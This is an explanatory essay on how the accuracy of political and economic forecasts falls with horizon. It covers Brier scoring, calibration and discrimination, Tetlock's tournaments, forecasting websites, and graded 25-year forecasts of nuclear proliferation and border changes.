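# How forecast accuracy falls with time, and how far ahead a superhuman forecaster could see

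## What does it mean for a forecast to lose accuracy with time?

Forecasts of political, economic and technological events generally become less accurate the further ahead the events are. That rough knowledge is enough for many purposes, but people designing an institution meant to last for generations, such as a pension fund or a constitution, need to know how many years ahead their beliefs about the future remain useful, and on which subjects, because they have to make binding choices now based on those beliefs. The same knowledge would be needed for an AI-run order, meaning a lasting political or institutional arrangement in which advanced AI makes or guides the decisions, since it might go on acting on its own predictions long after its founders had died.

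There are plenty of long-range predictions from the past, but many are hard to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a grant-maker's review of the subject, lists vague wording as one obstacle, which is often worse for long-range forecasts than for short ones. The review includes a 1975 forecast that a system of relay satellites would handle data at gigabit rates by 2000. The forecast has a date and a threshold, so somebody could check it in 2000. But it has no probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecaster thought it nearly certain or just more likely than not.

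The tools for grading probabilities come mostly from meteorology, where forecasters often learn within days whether they were right. Researchers who study political and economic forecasts have adopted these tools.

### Scoring a forecast

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date its outcome becomes known. For example, a forecast made in January 2027 that a treaty has a 90% chance of being in force in January 2037 has a horizon of ten years.

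The usual way to grade it is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then square the gap between that number and the stated probability. If the treaty survives, the 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the treaty collapses, it scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average over many questions runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, so lower is better. (Old papers can confuse a reader here. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", which makes his scores exactly double today's.)

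Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, and squaring the gap between forecast and outcome achieves this. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%. If she says 100%, she can expect 0.30, a worse score, since lower is better. Any number other than 70% would give her a worse expected score.

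A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. A 90% forecast may have been right even if the event didn't happen, because one in ten such forecasts should fail. Only an average score over many questions, compared with a baseline, can show whether a forecaster has any skill.

### Three meanings of "chance"

People often ask whether a forecaster "beats chance". There are at least three things this can mean, and they are very unequal tests.

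The weakest opponent is a coin flip, in the sense of saying 50% every time. That scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Actually tossing the coin and announcing the result as a certainty would be worse, at 0.5 on average.)

A harder benchmark to beat is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time. A forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.81 on the tenth of cases where it happens and 0.01 on the rest, an average of 0.09. That is far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, even though this forecaster knows nothing about any particular case. In general, always stating a base rate of p scores p × (1 − p) on average, so the score improves as the event gets rarer.

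Another simple forecast is that nothing will change, which meteorologists call persistence. For a question such as whether a border will move, this means saying 0% every time. If the event happens 10% of the time, persistence scores 0.10, nearly as good as the base rate. It is hard to beat on slow-moving variables, meaning quantities or statuses that seldom change from one year to the next. For other variables, its accuracy depends on the horizon. Today's weather is a fair guide to tomorrow's but a poor one to the weather in three weeks, which the long-run average predicts better. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) treats the long-run average and persistence as the two usual standards for judging weather forecasts.

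Skill is how much more accurate a forecaster is than a stated simple method of this sort. It is usually calculated as 1 − (the forecaster's Brier score / the simple method's Brier score). Zero means the forecaster is no better than the simple method, and a negative number means worse. On those 10% events, a forecaster who scores 0.06 has a skill of 1 − 0.06/0.09, or 33%, over the base rate. The same forecasts have a skill of 76% over a coin flip. *Forecast verification*, a web reference maintained by meteorologists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but not very useful.

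The choice of benchmark matters most at long horizons. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, asked specialists and others how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists' average Brier score rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at twenty-five, so their error more than doubled. But a longer window gives an event more time to happen, and the score for stating the base rate rose from 0.02 to 0.10. Compared with the base rate, the specialists did about equally well at five years and had roughly half the error at twenty-five. It would be odd to conclude that they were better at predicting the distant future, because only one of the 42 five-year questions ended in a new nuclear power, which left them almost nothing to predict at that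 horizon.

Tetlock and colleagues also extended the curve and projected that the specialists would still beat 50–50 guessing a century ahead. This is a weak test, because a forecaster who knew only the base rate, p, would do at least as well as 50–50 guessing at any horizon. Their expected Brier score, p × (1 − p), never exceeds the 0.25 that 50–50 guessing earns. But the base rate can be hard to know. Tetlock and colleagues point out that their own base-rate benchmark used frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997, when the forecasters answered.

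### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score but differ in calibration and discrimination. One forecaster's score can also get worse with time because calibration, discrimination, or both get worse.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance and twenty of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated on those events. Discrimination, which some papers call resolution or refinement, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who always states the base rate has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

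The AUC is a common measure of discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was rated more likely than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the forecasts sort events perfectly, and 0.5 means they sort no better than chance. The AUC ignores calibration, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

An invented example shows how the two diverge as the horizon grows. A federation has a hundred provinces, and ten of them default on their debts each year. A forecaster estimates each province's chance of defaulting in 2060, first twenty years ahead, then five, then one.

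| Horizon | Forecasts for 2060 | Defaults in 2060 | Brier score | Skill over the base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% for 20 provinces, 2.5% for 80 | 8 and 2 | 0.0675 | 25% | 0.83 |
| 5 years | 30% for 20 provinces, 5% for 80 | 6 and 4 | 0.08 | 11% | 0.72 |
| 20 years | 10% for all 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0% | 0.50 |

Calibration is perfect in every row. Eight is 40% of twenty, four is 5% of eighty, and so on. The rows differ in how well the forecaster can tell the provinces apart. Twenty years out she has no idea which will be in trouble, so she rightly gives them all the same probability. A forecaster with little information should move her probabilities towards the base rate, and if she moves them by the right amount she can stay calibrated at any horizon.

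In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the split from differences between scores. The penalty for miscalibration is how much the score improves when each stated probability is corrected to the frequency that actually followed it. In the table, this penalty is zero. The credit for discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate. One year ahead, they score 0.0675 against 0.09, a credit of 0.0225, which has disappeared by twenty years.

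Something close to this happens with real forecasts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) applied the same split to US inflation forecasts from 1991 to 2019, taken from a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. These forecasts were single figures rather than probabilities, but squared error divides up in the same way. For the quarter already under way, the forecasts accounted for almost 70% of the variation in inflation. One quarter further ahead, they accounted for almost none of it, but miscalibration stayed close to zero throughout. The forecasters still did much better than a standard statistical model that extrapolated from past inflation, because the model was badly calibrated and had hardly any more discrimination.

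Weather forecasts several weeks ahead behave similarly. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses the example of forecasts from June 2019 of unusually low temperatures in Europe. Their AUC was 0.859 for days 5 to 11 and 0.593 for days 19 to 32. The later probabilities still matched the observed frequencies fairly well in the range where most of them lay.

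Forecasts can lose calibration as well as discrimination at longer horizons. Pohle also examined the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, including the level that inflation should stay below three times out of four. Forecasts of this level had lost nearly all their discrimination by three quarters ahead. Beyond that they also lost calibration, and at six quarters their average error was 0.52, compared with 0.35 for a single fixed level. At the longer horizons, inflation tended to be slightly lower when the Bank had set the level higher. The sample is only 57 quarters and includes the 2008 financial crisis, so one bad stretch may account for some of this. Still, a careful institution's longer forecasts did worse than a fixed level would have. Calibration far ahead also depends on having the right base rate, which a forecaster can only estimate from the past, and the future may be different.

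### What a planner loses

The two failures have different consequences for a planner. Suppose the federation's treasury can prevent a province from defaulting by spending 20 million beforehand to prop it up, and that a default costs 100 million. Propping up a province is then worth it if its chance of default is above 20%.

With the one-year forecasts, the treasury supports the twenty provinces rated at 40% and two of the others default, for a total cost of 600 million. With the five-year forecasts, the cost is 800 million. With the twenty-year forecasts, no province crosses the threshold, so the treasury supports none of them and pays 1,000 million for ten defaults. These forecasts are useless for deciding which provinces to help, but they still give the right total number of defaults. A treasury that expects about ten can set aside the right reserve and wait to see which provinces need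 it.

Now suppose the twenty-year forecaster is miscalibrated and says 25% for every province. The treasury props up all hundred and spends 2,000 million, twice what it would have lost by doing nothing. Her Brier score is 0.1125, which is 0.0225 worse than the base rate's 0.09. The base rate is worse than the one-year forecasts by the same amount, but at these prices the miscalibration costs 1,000 million and the lost discrimination 400 million. These costs would differ at other prices, and a small error in the base rate may not change any decision. But an institution that knows its forecasts no longer discriminate between cases can hold reserves and put off choices, while one that hasn't noticed its loss of calibration will keep making confident choices, including some expensive ones.

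### Two explanations

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) gives two general explanations for poor predictions, which could also explain why discrimination fades. The forecasters' data and methods may not be good enough, or the outcome may be to some extent unpredictable. The paper compares predicting the return of a comet with predicting the roll of a die. Enough work will fix a bad prediction of the comet, but even a perfect forecaster can only state the odds for the die.

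For human forecasters, the first explanation covers evidence they overlooked, weighed badly, or could have gathered but did not. The second is irreducible uncertainty, which remains even when a forecaster makes the best possible use of all the information obtainable at the time. A predictability limit is the horizon beyond which this uncertainty is so large that no obtainable forecast of a given quantity has useful skill. Both explanations can apply to the same forecast, and how much each contributes varies by subject.

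A loss of accuracy looks the same under either view. Pohle could not tell from the inflation data whether the survey's forecasters were neglecting information, lacked it, or were looking for information that did not exist, and he thinks this is generally hard to settle with data. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, go further and warn against declaring any open, changing system predictable or unpredictable, partly because new kinds of data have begun to allow accurate predictions of life outcomes where conventional surveys had shown little predictive power. In the federation, the disagreement is about whether someone with better data and judgement could have scored below the 0.09 in the bottom row of the table, twenty years ahead, or whether nothing yet existed in 2040 that would have distinguished one province from another.

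## How fast does accuracy fall in forecasting tournaments?

Forecasting tournaments give the best evidence of how quickly people's forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. In a tournament, many people give probabilities for the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the two best-known projects. The first asked political experts about events that were mostly one to five years away. The second recruited many more people and asked about events that were usually only months away.

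### Experts over one to five years

The first project, Expert Political Judgment, ran for almost twenty years and led to a 2005 book of the same name. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, says the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience in their field.

Tetlock asked each expert about four countries, two in the expert's field and two outside it. The questions covered about seventeen subjects per country, and for each subject the expert rated three possible futures from 0 to 10. For example, the largest party in parliament could lose its position, keep it or strengthen it, and economic growth could speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Most subjects had a near and a far version, such as the next election and the next two elections, or the next two years and the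 next five. Some experts also did special exercises, such as forecasting whether there would be a war in the Persian Gulf, or whether technology shares were in a bubble and, if so, when it would burst.

Some of the questions covered periods of ten or twenty-five years, but hardly any of those had come due by 2005. The book therefore compares "short-term" forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" forecasts, mostly of three to five years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, reproduces the scores. The "non-experts" are mostly professionals answering outside their own field.

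| Forecasts | Calibration score (lower is better) | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination score (higher is better) | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

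The experts' forecasts got slightly worse. Muehlhauser had heard that expert accuracy declines toward chance within five years, but writes that the differences were smaller than he had assumed.

Whether the experts were close to chance depends on the definition of chance. Their discrimination score fell from 0.027 to 0.021, where guessing scores zero. They kept nearly four-fifths of their original score, so by this standard they were still far above chance.

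Against the base rate they look much worse. A forecaster's margin over the base rate is roughly the discrimination score minus the calibration score. For the experts' short-term forecasts the margin is 0.027 − 0.023, or 0.004 in their favour. For the long-term forecasts it is 0.021 − 0.026, or 0.005 against them. They started barely ahead of the base rate and ended barely behind it. (The non-experts went from 0.001 behind to 0.001 ahead, so I would not make much of differences this small.)

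The experts' main fault was giving too much probability to upheavals and too little to things staying as they were. They did this more than the non-experts did, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who applied one big theory to everything made the weakest long-term forecasts.

### The claim that experts sink to chance

Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in this research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". They also saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. Popular accounts often went further and described the experts as no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

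Tetlock and colleagues corrected this in 2024. They agree that specialists struggled to do better than people from other fields, and had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But they deny that the experts did as badly as the dart-throwing chimpanzee. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, for specialists and generalists alike, at a rate that depended on the region, the historical period and the subject. The project's main results do not directly show whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years. The few forecasts for ten and twenty-five years came from small side exercises that nobody could fully grade until 2022.

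The chimpanzee in this story gives each of the three futures a one-third chance. Collins reports that the experts barely outperformed it, though they also outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The experts' lead over the chimpanzee was so small that it is easy to see how the story spread that they did no better.

The events were more predictable than the experts' poor showing suggests, since statistical models did far better on the same material. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, writes that even simple rules extending the recent past beat the experts. LeCompte writes that the experts beat or tied some of the simple rules and lost badly only to the more elaborate models. In both accounts, the experts failed to use some of the information available at the time.

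### Superforecasters a year ahead

Tetlock's second project, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a four-year tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Most of its forecasts were made one to six months ahead. The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters and compared them with everyone else.

The Open Philanthropy review reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports. It plots AUC (0.5 is chance) against the number of days left before a question closed. About 375 days out, ordinary forecasters were close to 0.5. Superforecasters were well above 0.5, and did about as well at 375 days as at 125. Just before the questions closed, both groups were nearly perfect.

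AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that, over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Superforecasters therefore had an advantage of at least 200 days on these questions, though AI Impacts warns that the result might not hold for other kinds of questions.

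In the chart, superforecasters lose no accuracy between four months and twelve, so perhaps they lose little by the second or third year. Muehlhauser thinks the results are at least compatible with accuracy falling "fairly slowly" at longer horizons, but he adds that we can't know.

There are reasons to be more cautious. A question that was open for three months contributes nothing to the chart at 375 days. Since most forecasts looked no more than six months ahead, the far end of the chart is probably based on a minority of long-running questions, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. The superforecasters' calibration could also have worsened as they forecast further ahead without changing the AUC.

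The ordinary forecasters' AUC of about 0.5 also depends on which questions were asked. If the organisers had added fifty questions about very unlikely events, such as Belgium invading France, almost everybody would have given them lower probabilities than the rest, and the ordinary forecasters' AUC would have risen without any improvement in their skill.

A reader commenting on the Open Philanthropy review argues that how well the future can be predicted depends on the question: the Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody can say how a coin will land then. The commenter complains that *Superforecasting* has almost nothing on how the questions were chosen. A tournament's accuracy curve would be high and flat if it asked only about the Sun, and low and flat if it asked only about coin tosses. The gap between the Good Judgment Project's two groups is still informative because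 both answered the same questions, but the slope of the project's curve may not carry over to a different set of questions.

### When distant forecasts score better

Two hobbyist forecasting websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, show how much the list can matter. On Metaculus, moderators decide how each question turned out, while on PredictionBook any user can. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, uses around 45,000 forecasts from each site to compare accuracy with horizon in three ways.

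The simplest analysis pooled all the forecasts. The correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so distant forecasts did very slightly worse on Metaculus and very slightly better on PredictionBook.

niplav then gave each question a single score and asked whether questions that took longer to resolve did worse. They didn't. The correlation was −0.05 on PredictionBook, so the longer questions had slightly better scores. On Metaculus it was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it was still indistinguishable from zero when niplav later repeated the work with fuller data on 916 questions.

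Only the third comparison gave the expected result. niplav compared early and late forecasts within each question, and on both sites the late ones were generally more accurate. On average, each extra day between forecast and resolution added about 0.003 to the Brier score on Metaculus, and slightly less on PredictionBook questions with at least ten forecasts.

Charles Dillon (2021), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found an even clearer reversal on PredictionBook. The last column below shows the score the same probabilities would be expected to earn if they were perfectly calibrated. This expected score is lower when people make forecasts nearer to 0% or 100%.

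| Horizon | Number of forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The better scores on long-range forecasts are much more likely to come from differences in the questions than from people predicting five years ahead better than one month ahead. From the top row to the bottom, the Brier score improves by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020, so nearly all of the improvement accompanies bolder forecasts. People writing questions about the distant future seem to have asked more often about things that forecasters could safely call unlikely. Dillon also checked whether different users were answering the long-range questions, and found no difference large enough to matter.

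A made-up example shows how the mix of questions can reverse the trend. Suppose forecasts about whether a border will move score 0.02 at one year and 0.06 at six, while forecasts about elections score 0.20 at one year and 0.24 at six. A website's one-year list has 20 border questions and 80 election questions, and its six-year list has 60 border questions and 40 election questions. Both kinds of forecast get worse with distance, but the average score improves from 0.164 on the one-year list to 0.132 on the six-year list. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled in different proportions. Both niplav and Dillon think it explains the PredictionBook result.

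On PredictionBook, events happened less often than people expected, and the shortfall was larger at longer horizons. Dillon fitted a simple correction to the more active users' forecasts. It lowers an 80% forecast to about 74% for horizons under a year and about 58% for horizons over five years. Few of the long-range forecasts were that high, so the average score hardly suffered. Dillon advises caution about these corrections, but they suggest that a confident forecast that something will happen deserves less trust when the date is far off.

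On Metaculus, Dillon found the usual fall in accuracy at longer horizons, with the score worsening from 0.151 for horizons under a year to 0.167 and 0.169 for the two longer groups. This may be partly due to the method, because many Metaculus questions were open long enough to collect forecasts at several horizons and so counted in more than one group. The groups therefore had more of their questions in common.

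Forecasters add to the problem when they can choose which questions to answer. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out that Brier scores don't account for which questions a person picked. Someone who answers only easy questions will look skilled, and if the easy questions are also the distant ones, the scores will understate how much accuracy falls with distance. *Expert Political Judgment* is less exposed to this problem than the websites are, because Tetlock chose the questions and asked the experts about most topics over both a near and a far period.

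### Deadlines

Following one question over time solves the problem of the mix of questions. But many questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date, and these get easier as the date approaches, even if the forecaster learns nothing useful about the future.

Suppose a region has a 0.2% chance of a large earthquake every day, regardless of what happened the day before. On 1 January a website posts a question about whether one will strike by the end of the year. A seismologist knows only the daily chance and whether an earthquake has already happened. With n days left and no earthquake so far, her forecast should be 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

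| Days left | Her forecast if no earthquake yet | Chance that one has already struck | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 52% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 180 | 30% | 31% | 0.15 |
| 90 | 16% | 42% | 0.08 |
| 30 | 6% | 49% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1% | 51% | 0.01 |

In January the forecaster does no better than someone who always says 50%, but by December she is almost always right. She improves because most of the year is over and she can look up what happened in it. Individual days don't become any easier to predict. The chance of an earthquake on 20 December is 0.2% whether she forecasts it on 1 January or on 19 December.

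Discrimination can be inflated too, if a question closes as soon as the event happens and the researcher counts the days back from closing. Suppose the researcher scores many such year-long questions, using the forecast made 30 days before each one closed. If there was no earthquake, the question closed on 31 December and the forecast was 6%. If an earthquake struck on 19 July, the forecast used is from 19 June, when more than half the year was left and her forecast was 32%. The questions that ended in an earthquake will nearly always have the higher forecasts, so her AUC will be close to 1, even though she has no idea which regions are about to have an earthquake. If the researcher instead counted back from the deadline and used only questions that were still open, her AUC would be 0.5 at every distance.

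The Good Judgment Project's chart counts days back from closing, so effects like these could explain some of the rise in accuracy towards the end. They can't easily explain the whole gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters, because both groups worked from the same list of questions. But superforecasters may have been quicker to lower their probabilities as time ran out, which could account for part of the gap.

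A better test keeps the event fixed and changes only how far ahead the forecast is made. One could ask the seismologist in January, June and November whether an earthquake will strike in the first week of December. She would give the same answer each time and get the same expected score, as she should, because she knows no more in November than in January. Weather services test their forecasts this way, and so do economists when they compare successive forecasts of inflation in a given quarter. Political tournaments have used this test less often.

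### Why the curves cannot be extended

niplav also tried to calculate how far ahead people can see. The method was to fit a curve to the Brier scores, on the assumption that they rise with distance and level off at 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The point where the curve reaches 0.24 then counts as the distance at which forecasts become practically worthless. niplav used two shapes of curve, a logistic one and an exponential one, for each of the three comparisons.

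| Comparison | Metaculus, logistic | PredictionBook, logistic | Metaculus, exponential | PredictionBook, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | 1,339 days | 6,639 days | 75 days | under a day |
| Between questions | 5 days | 1 day | 9 days | under a day |
| Within a question, mean | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 10²¹ years | 4.4 years | 123 years |
| Within a question, median | 4.2 days | 4.2 days | 4.6 days | 4.6 days |

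The largest of these is tens of billions of times the age of the universe. The numbers differ widely, and niplav tells readers not to believe them too much.

For the pooled PredictionBook forecasts, one curve puts the limit at 18 years and the other at less than two hours. The curves fit the data about equally badly, with average squared errors of 0.051 and 0.058, so the answer depends on which curve is used. Part of the problem is that PredictionBook scores were slightly better for longer-range forecasts, while the method allows only curves on which scores get worse. The fitted exponential curve therefore rises to its ceiling almost immediately and stays flat.

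Another cause of the enormous averages is that on some questions the early forecasts were about as good as the late ones, so the fitted curve is almost level and takes a very long time to reach 0.24. A few such questions are enough to dominate the mean.

The medians look more sensible, but they are probably an artifact of the fitting software, since they are identical on two very different websites. Under niplav's settings, the natural starting values for the software's search are a slope of −1 and an intercept of 1 for the logistic curve, and 0.5 for the exponential. Those values give 4.18 and 4.64 days, exactly the medians that niplav reports. The software seems never to have moved from its starting values on a large share of the questions.

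The method would fail even with better data, because the ceiling of 0.25 is wrong for many subjects. Forecasts about rare events may never come near it. Someone who always states a base rate of 2% will score about 0.02 at any distance, so the method would imply that her foresight is unlimited. Deadlines cause the opposite error. The seismologist's expected score is 0.48 × (1 − 0.998ⁿ), which has the same form as niplav's exponential curve and reaches 0.24 at about 345 days. By this method, she can see not quite a year ahead, even though her knowledge of the daily risk is equally good for tomorrow and for ten years from now.

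There is also very little data for the long-range forecasts that matter most. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts on either site were made more than a year ahead, and the longest in niplav's first Metaculus dataset was under four years. When niplav moved to the fuller Metaculus data, the logistic estimate for pooled forecasts fell from 1,339 days to 638. An estimate this sensitive to the data is a poor guide to accuracy over the next decade, let alone the next century. To measure accuracy ten or twenty-five years ahead, researchers need forecasts made that long ago and worded precisely enough to grade.

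## Can anything in human affairs be forecast ten to twenty-five years ahead?

Some things can be forecast that far ahead, judging by the few long-range forecasts that researchers have graded. The best of these come from side exercises in Expert Political Judgment and cover nuclear weapons and national borders, up to twenty-five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

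In 1988, thirteen forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list of 21 was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. (One entry on the list covered any terrorist group or other sub-national actor.) In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also judged 40 cases in which a border might change through secession, force or negotiation. In both years, forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

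Tetlock counted people as experts if the subject was central to their professional work. That gave him four experts on nuclear proliferation in 1988 and eleven in 1997, along with nine on borders. The remaining forecasters were well-educated people from other fields.

Few people expected forecasters to show any skill at twenty-five years, so Tetlock chose slow-moving variables to give them a reasonable chance of showing some. He also excluded the easiest questions, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. Of the remaining questions, 12% of those about nuclear weapons and 23% of those about borders ended in a change within twenty-five years. The table gives the Brier scores.

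| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Experts | Non-experts | Always stating the base rate | Always saying "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
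| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Over all three horizons, the nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Forecasters' error grew with the horizon on both the border and nuclear questions, but it grew 2.5 times faster on borders, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. The questions themselves became harder at a similar rate, since the error from stating the base rate grew by about 0.08 on both subjects between five and twenty-five years. On borders the forecasters' error grew by about as much, so their lead over the base rate shrank from about a third less error at five and ten years to about an eighth less at twenty-five. The nuclear experts' lead grew.

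The nuclear experts' advantage was almost entirely in discrimination. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that went nuclear within twenty-five years and 9% to those that did not, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts did slightly worse than the non-experts. They gave 37% to the cases that changed and 14% to those that stayed the same, compared with the non-experts' 41% and 14%. Calibration was good in every group.

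The nuclear experts caught more of the real cases, and not simply by raising the alarm more often. When they rated a country more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. In 1997, one forecaster said that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

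Most forecasters also made a logical mistake. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over twenty-five. Forecasters who gave 10% or more for the shortest period usually gave less than this rule implies for the longer ones. The nuclear experts came closest to following it, though some of the others may have expected the danger to fall. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at twenty-five years, so part of the long-range error was random scatter in individual judgments.

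### How much the 25-year scores can prove

The five nuclear questions that ended in "yes" involve only three countries. India was on the 1988 list, and Pakistan and North Korea were on both. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so there were effectively two episodes to foresee.

The 25-year forecasts in this study also cover nearer events, because they ask whether something will happen at any time within twenty-five years. Anyone who in 1997 gave Pakistan a high chance of going nuclear earned credit at all three horizons for an event one year away. Only one of the five cases, North Korea's test, came more than ten years after the forecast. The 1988 group, which had four experts, answered eighteen years before that test. The evidence that experts can foresee a country going nuclear more than a decade ahead is therefore limited to that group's answers about North Korea.

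There is more evidence that the experts could tell which countries would not go nuclear. Brazil, Sweden, Turkey and many others on the lists remained non-nuclear for the full twenty-five years, and the experts gave such countries lower chances of going nuclear than the non-experts did. Ruling out countries this way is useful, but it is different from predicting a change.

The border cases have similar problems. Seven of the nine changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia, and four of the nine came within the first five years.

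The answer scale was also crude. It had steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told people to round very small chances down to zero. As a result, 65% of the judgments were zero, the same answer someone assuming no change would have given, so the forecasters' entire lead over that method comes from the other 35%. The rounding hardly affects Brier scores, but it hides whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, which matters a great deal for events like nuclear war.

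Tetlock and colleagues found that the nuclear experts' lead over the other forecasters was statistically significant, but the lead is less certain than their test implies. The test treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, although the three horizons overlap and most of the countries appear in both years.

Hindsight made the base-rate benchmark harder to beat, but giving Sweden the same chance as Pakistan made it easier. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that four questions could reproduce most of the experts' answers: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure could change its mind. A checklist like this might have matched the experts with much less effort, and its forecasts would still have counted as successful long-range forecasts.

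Tetlock and colleagues describe how two schools of thought would read the results. One school, the Radical Skeptics, thinks small accidents can change the course of history, so any apparent long-range skill is luck and won't last. Skeptics can point out that Tetlock chose easy questions in a calm period, and that expertise didn't help on borders. They can also point to the forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, while the non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one.

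The Moderate Meliorists think that some subjects and periods are more predictable than others, and that people can find out which. They can reply that the nuclear experts would still have had a lead if some events had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, for example, the lead would have been slightly larger. The difference between the two subjects also makes some sense to them, because the engineering of a bomb, unlike the causes of secession, follows well-understood principles.

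To make the dispute more precise, Tetlock and colleagues imagine each school predicting how large the experts' lead would be in a well-designed study, measured in standard deviations. A Skeptic might expect zero, give or take 0.1, and a Meliorist 0.2, give or take 0.15. The lead on nuclear questions was 0.4, which is four margins of error from the Skeptic's guess and about 1.3 from the Meliorist's. On border questions the experts had no lead, as the Skeptic would expect.

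Even the non-experts beat the base rate on borders ten years ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing in politics is foreseeable beyond five years. But nobody knows what share of important political questions resemble the ones in the study. The study also gives little guidance beyond the longest horizon it tested. A curve fitted to the border scores reaches the level of 50–50 guessing just after fifty years, but it rests on three horizons from one period of history.

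### Grading old predictions

A sample of 82 questions is small, but thousands of older long-range forecasts are in print. Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in them for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value. Some are vaguely worded or lack probabilities. Others are precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The available sources don't give a count for that year, and they leave some doubt about what counts as a city.

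Even a forecast that clearly came true may show no skill, and the old exercises rarely let us compare forecasts with those of a simple method or with other people's answers to the same questions. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most famous studies ever went back to check the forecasts. And since none of the exercises randomly assigned methods to forecasters, we can't tell from a good record which method made the forecasts accurate.

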